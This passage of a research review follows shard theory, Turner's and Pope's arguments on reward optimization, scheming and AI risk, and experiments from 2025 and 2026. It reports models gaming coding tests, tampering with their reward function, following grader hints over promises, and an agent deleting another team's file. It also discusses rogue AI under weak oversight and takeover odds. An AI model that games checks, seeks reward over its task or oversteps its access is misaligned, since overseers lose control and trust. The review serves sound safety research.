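Shard theory partly answers the first objection. If the robot learns most of its thinking by predicting what it observes, as language models do with text, it doesn't have to learn to think from reward. The objection about reflection is harder to answer. Turner's argument explains why an agent would protect its values against outside interference, but not how it would settle a conflict between a diamond shard and a dozen others. The trainers can't predict which shard will win just by knowing which is strongest today, since, as Soares pointed out, a doubt that is barely noticeable now can last longer than an obvious enthusiasm.

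John Wentworth raised a different problem. Turner hadn't explained why the robot wouldn't learn to earn its reward by some unintended route.

### Good answers reached for bad reasons

If reward shapes how an agent thinks, rewarding only good answers may not be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025) reports a test of this idea. Ariana Azarbal ran the experiments, and Turner, who mentored the project, suggested the hypothesis.

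The team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt encouraged cheating, and the model cheated 28% of the time. The team drew ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the encouraging prompt.

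The model cheated more often afterward on new problems of the same kind. When the team trained it on its honest answers with the prompt unchanged, it cheated less. The difference seems to come partly from the reasoning before the answers. The model mentioned test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered a workaround for the wrong tests and then wrote correct code. Training on such examples without the prompt taught the model to think about cheating when nobody had brought it up.

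The same data also made GPT-4o cheat more. Two GPT-4.1 models that had cheated often before this training cheated less after it, but still more than after ordinary training on honest answers. A plausible explanation is that their reasoning already included cheating, so the honest endings had a larger effect on them.

Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. The view deserves some credit, since it helped him think of the experiment. But the team trained the model on text that included the reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the model produced more reasoning of that kind. One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that the 2022 essay makes a stronger claim, about hidden computations that training never scores directly. Another suggested training on the answers alone and expected most of the effect to vanish.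 The team used supervised training rather than RL, on one kind of coding task, and thought the effect was almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

### Cheating and wanting reward

By 2025, language models were cheating on coding tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He drafted a post conceding that his essay was partly wrong, but then decided that the essay was about something other than this cheating. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025), published that December, distinguishes two behaviors that are both called "reward hacking". In reward optimization, an AI pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it scores well by an unintended route, such as hardcoding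 the answers to a test. Turner thought that nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming.

Current cheating rates mostly measure specification gaming too. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer, which is closer to reward optimization, but a single rate can't show how often that happened or why. The spread between models suggests that modern training doesn't have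 to produce heavy cheating.

Turner relied on an Anthropic experiment for evidence about reward optimization. Researchers trained Claude on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, ending with a chance to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong general urge to tamper, at least in that model. It isn't evidence about whether an AI would leave the reward function alone but choose whatever it expects to score well, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for that. Even a model that writes about getting higher reward may be using the word loosely, imitating text about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

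The distinction affects what developers should do, because protecting the reward function would become far more important if they expected an AI to pursue its reward above all. But some readers doubted that the distinction mattered. One commenter couldn't tell how to classify an AI that had been told to make a program run faster and had rewritten the timer to report zero. Byrnes compared the timer to a camera, an input to the reward function rather than part of it, which would make this specification gaming. Others noted that an AI in use may have no reward signal to seize, so the two kinds of AI could behave much the same.

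Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent, like a child, would form other values before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may act out what they have read about AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately train a model to put reward first.

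He still predicts that it won't happen spontaneously, and he set conditions for proving him wrong. A published result would have to show an RL-trained system that does all of the following:

- It chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70% of cases across varied tasks.
- It learned this from standard RL, without instructions or demonstrations to maximize reward.
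- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is that RL alone would not be responsible for the behavior. To refute it, researchers would also have to find the behavior in a model trained on no text about AI, show that the behavior persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AI, or trace it to RL in some other way.

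### Evidence from 2026

The most relevant test since then comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their graders, meaning whatever scores their work. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is a simple difference:

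grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the leadership prefers it

If the copies used the style 80% and 30% of the time, for instance, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-only RL run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as RL went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed comparatively flat. In a separate test, a model had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend, in which the model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities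 training.

These results don't meet Turner's conditions. Højmark and colleagues didn't test for tampering, and their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. But Turner's conditions are stricter than his original claim. The 2022 definition of a reward optimizer required only a reliable preference for reward over the task and didn't mention tampering. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4. One such answer doesn't establish a reliable preference, but together with the growing gap it counts against Turner's 2022 forecast.

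Other evidence from the same year fits shard theory better. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026) describes models that learned through RL to cheat. They picked up many situation-dependent tricks and a slight drive to use them, and they sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar settings. They showed little sign of a general disposition that carried over to situations where success or reward wasn't easy to get.

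## What Pope and Turner now say about AI risk

Pope and Turner both came to think that the best-known arguments for an AI catastrophe are weak. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope estimated the chance of doom at around 5%. Later that year, he and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, excluding cases where people misuse AI. Oregon State University reported that by February 2024 his estimate for "pure AI doom" was below 1%. These figures may not cover the same outcomes, so his view may have changed less than they suggest.

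### Evolution and the sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI described a scenario he called the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI suddenly becomes good enough at general problem-solving to master fields like physics and bioengineering, but whatever made it behave well in training fails to carry over. His main analogy was human evolution. Hunger and sexual desire led people's ancestors to pass on their genes, but once people were clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms.

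Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, traced the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. An animal learns all its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Human culture let some of that learning survive. Pope assumed that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

updates per generation ≈ 2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

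Evolution makes one update in that time. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the resulting network, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the training code. Pope argued that a developer could repeat evolution's leap only by building a learner inside the learner, giving the inner one billions of times more optimization than the outer one, leaving human values out of its objective and never intervening. He compared this to using landmines as hubcaps, where the resulting explosions would not be evidence about cars built without them.

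Critics disputed his account of human history. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, written in response to the essay winning first prize, called it misleading about evolution. One objection was that many other animals also pass on information non-genetically. Pope answered that those channels were already carrying about as much as they could, so the information couldn't accumulate over generations. Another reader pointed out that people seem to have made a second leap when they took up farming, long after culture began. Pope's mechanism doesn't obviously explain that leap.

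Steven Byrnes made a more basic criticism in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* in January 2025. He wrote that progress requires people to come up with ideas and pass them on, to select the good ones, and to keep building on those, and that Pope had discussed the first requirement at length but left out the other two. Byrnes's example was a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data, because they can judge for themselves which ideas make sense. Byrnes wrote that public AI models couldn't yet build up knowledge this way to any significant degree, but he left open that they might within a year.

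An AI that could do so might go far beyond its training. Its discoveries would also give it options it never faced in training, as the invention of birth control did for people. Byrnes doesn't think evolution is a great analogy for AI training either. He and Pope disagree mainly about whether an AI could get that far beyond its training by thinking, without new experiments or larger training runs.

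### Pope's two exceptions

Pope described two ways fast progress could happen. AIs might do AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out their own new training data, for example by running very quick cycles of biological experiments. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, and he thought researchers could study both in advance using existing systems.

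He also expected alignment methods to keep working as AI capabilities advanced. He listed eight of these methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's answers determine the reward. He then listed eleven recent improvements in capabilities, such as better optimizers and more efficient ways to scale up training. That makes 88 pairs, and he didn't expect a catastrophic conflict in any of them. He called measuring the conflicts very important and noted that anyone could start by picking a pair at random.

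The data-gathering route worried him more. Current models get their values much more from their training data than from their design, so a model that repeatedly rewrites its own data could drift away from human values in ways that are hard to predict.

The list is reasonable evidence about ordinary engineering changes, but weaker evidence about an AI much more capable than its overseers, since none of the eleven improvements had produced one. Byrnes wrote in a comment on his 2025 review that optimists say an AI robustly motivated to be obedient will be guided by that motivation in a wide range of new situations, while pessimists ask whether it has that motivation in the first place.

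### The reply to Yudkowsky

In early 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity, and Pope responded claim by claim.

Yudkowsky pictured the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, so that an AI would probably be very alien. Pope replied that the minds people can build in the near future occupy a small part of that space, because developers train them largely on human text, with methods he considers close to the brain's. He also cited an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers, which researchers had trained by varying only 40, as evidence that training leaves less room for variety than one might expect. This supports the idea that networks trained in similar ways end up similar, but it is weaker evidence that they would share values, since two people with nearly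 identical brains can want very different things.

Yudkowsky also liked to cite people's taste for ice cream. Evolution shaped our ancestors to seek foods like honey and meat, but their descendants prefer ice cream, which didn't exist then. Pope thought this example confuses putting a trained learner in a new environment with training new learners on new data. In his view, people today are new learners who get a reward when they eat ice cream and learn to want it, much as the baby learned to want juice. The lesson he drew for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

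He acknowledged that this isn't easy, partly because developers often use learned reward functions they don't fully understand. The coding models that learned to cheat on tests in 2025 suggest that it is hard even when the reward is a program people wrote themselves.

Another of Yudkowsky's test problems was to get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Pope saw no reason why a good alignment method should be able to do this. Nobody could raise a child to care only about copying strawberries. An AI learns a tendency more easily when its data contain many examples of it, and there are many examples of people acting on human values. He would therefore train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions and doing science, and have people supervise its work on the strawberry.

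Pope also rejected the comparison between alignment and computer security, where a defense that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none because attackers adapt. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time has no such opponent, since gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) doesn't adapt to defeat it. But Pope recognized an exception, which is that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an intelligent opponent. How reassuring a 99% success rate is therefore depends on how much damage a single failure can do.

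### Is AI easy to control?

In late 2023, Pope and Belrose argued in *AI is easy to control* that people have far better tools for shaping AIs than for shaping each other. Parents can only use examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up fairly kind. Developers can read and change every number in a network, reset its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. If an AI were secretly planning murder, they argued, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuits involved and reuse them to improve performance.

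Byrnes replied that December, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, with several objections:

- **Access.** Being able to read every number in a network doesn't mean understanding it. If a model answers "apple", it might take decades of work to explain satisfyingly why it didn't answer "banana". Pope told another critic that the argument had almost nothing to do with this kind of explanation.
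- **Upbringing.** Children mostly become kind because evolution gave them the drives for it. Byrnes guessed that these drives would fill hundreds of lines of code, and nobody knows what the lines are.
- **Other designs.** The argument relies on features of language models. An AI that keeps learning as it works, like a brain, would be a slightly different system after reading the morning paper, so earlier experiments on it might no longer apply. And a person can harbor a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process removing it.
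- **Other people.** Even if a safe method exists, somebody will build an AI that badly wants some result, whether to win a war, to get rich or just to see what happens.

Belrose thought the argument would hold for any AI that developers could align by directly adjusting its internals, not just language models. She also argued that good people have kept dangerous ones more or less under control for millennia, so good AIs could probably do the same with rogue ones.

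The last of Byrnes's objections is the most damaging to the 1% estimate, because it would hold even if Pope and Belrose were right about everything technical. An estimate of the chance of a takeover has to cover what careless developers do as well as what careful ones could do. Belrose's answer requires the well-behaved AIs to stay ahead, and she called the evidence on whether attack or defense would have the advantage "pretty mixed".

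### Counting possible schemers

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argued against one of the main reasons for expecting AIs to scheme, which the AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a long report. The argument is that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal because it behaves well only to gain power later. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest AIs, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

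Belrose and Pope applied the same reasoning to addition. A network is to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, which makes 100 million possible questions with 19,999 possible answers. Suppose it trains on 992 of the questions. The number of ways to answer all 100 million while getting those 992 right is:

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all possible networks that fit the training data give wrong answers on nearly every new question. If we judged only by counting them, we would expect a trained network to be unable to add numbers it hasn't seen, but real networks learn to do it. Training strongly favors some solutions over others, so the number of bad solutions alone doesn't show that a bad one is likely.

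They also questioned the idea that an AI stores its goal in one place, where training could put any goal. In their view, which is close to shard theory, an AI learns habits that different situations activate, and people describe some of the resulting patterns as goals. They added that even an explicit internal objective need not lead to scheming. Suppose a hospital's planning system proposes many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If it searches harder, it will probably find plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating, but there is no particular reason for the search to produce plans that involve blackmail.

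Their conclusion was that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Byrnes objected in the comments that the addition example doesn't carry over. Small networks can't scheme, so their success at generalizing is little evidence about systems that can. An AI that can plan and deceive could have almost any goal and still behave perfectly in training, because good behavior serves that goal. One reader had given the essay a grudging +9 in a review and cut it to +1 because of this reply, but still saw some merit in the essay's main point. In the CoinRun game, agents had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to fix the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the data.

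The essay refutes the simple version of the counting argument, which removes a reason to expect scheming but doesn't bring the probability down to one in a thousand. To justify that figure, Belrose and Pope needed positive evidence that training works against schemers. They sketched this case only briefly and left the full argument for a later post. One of their points was that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue.

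### Pope's worries about power

Pope's main concerns in February 2024 were about people. He told Oregon State University that the public should worry more about a few organizations controlling most AI resources. He also mentioned more effective censorship and a "values lock-in", in which social progress stops. These worries follow from his optimism about controlling AI. If AIs are easier to control than people, a government or company that now needs many people to cooperate could instead use AIs that don't refuse.

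He had made a related point in 2023 about proposals to pause AI development, arguing that AI tends to centralize power by default and that regulation, including a pause, can make this better or worse depending on the details.

The newest post on Pope's LessWrong page is the counting essay of February 2024. His last documented view of AI risk also dates from 2024, before the reasoning models and AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

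### Turner on deception and on stories about AI

In March 2024 Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk means existential risk), a memo he had written for a retreat, drawing on a draft of the counting essay. He agreed that the counting argument provides almost no evidence for scheming, and called the arguments for deceptive AI in general "flimsy". He also objected to asking whether deception is the default outcome, because he thought there had never been good evidence for singling out that possibility. He thought the matter urgent because activists and researchers were in Washington asking for new policies, some of which he believed rested on unsound arguments.

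Turner has said that alignment looks easier than it did in mid-2022. But in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (March 2025), he suggested a new way it could go wrong, in which models learn to misbehave partly from text about misbehaving AIs. A model trained on thousands of stories and essays in which AIs deceive their makers may learn that this is how AIs act. Developers could filter out such text or add examples of AIs that behave well.

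Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data with varying amounts of text about good and bad AIs. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that such text affects behavior, at least in models of this size, but it doesn't show how much of leading models' misbehavior comes from it.

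The result also complicates Pope's reply to Yudkowsky, because the human text that may well make AIs more like people also contains a lot about AIs that turn against people.

### Why Turner left Google DeepMind

By 2026 Turner's public criticism was mostly about institutions. In an essay published that July, he wrote that he began campaigning in January for Google to stop selling cloud services to federal immigration agencies, after their officers shot and killed two people. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow "all lawful use". Turner then tried to keep Google from accepting such terms.

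Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean and Turner both signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also asked Stuart Russell, the head of his old lab at Berkeley, for help. According to Turner, Russell's association for safe and ethical AI promised to poll its members on a statement and never did.

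Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with two main rules. Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and it would not turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-person body would review contracts, and staff would learn each year whether management had overruled it. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never did.

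Google's deal, reported on April 27, allowed the Pentagon to use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no power to veto lawful government decisions. Turner considered the restrictions non-binding and resigned.

Google called providing access to its commercial models under industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Hassabis has said that the company's principles haven't changed and that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replied that Google's 2018 principles had ruled out weapons and certain surveillance altogether, and that Hassabis had co-written the February 2025 post announcing the removal of those bans. Google does sometimes turn down military work.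 Bloomberg reported that it dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review.

Turner concluded that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm." He acknowledged that Anthropic had stood firm but thought one company's example was too little to depend on. When Dean left Google later in the summer to start a company, Turner welcomed this as honoring the pledge, though he noted that no public information linked the departure to the deal.

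Turner also connected the deal to existential risk. One of the best ways to catch an AI deceiving people is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He guessed that the military would run Google's AI in its own secured data centers, where Google couldn't monitor it and where, by default, nobody would have the training to do so. Weak oversight and access to powerful people and infrastructure would make such a place attractive to a rogue AI. In his 2024 essay, Turner denied that there was good evidence for expecting deception by default, which is consistent with still wanting someone to check for it.

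Turner was unemployed when the essay came out and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

### How other researchers saw the risk in 2026

Some researchers have moved closer to Pope's view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

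Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, is much more worried. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that he told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The same month, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that unless development slows, he sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

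Christiano's scenario involves AIs rapidly improving AI, which is the first of the two exceptions in Pope's evolution essay, so Pope's case against the evolutionary analogy doesn't rebut it. Pope expected existing alignment methods to keep working in that case with ordinary engineering work. Christiano disagrees. He thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
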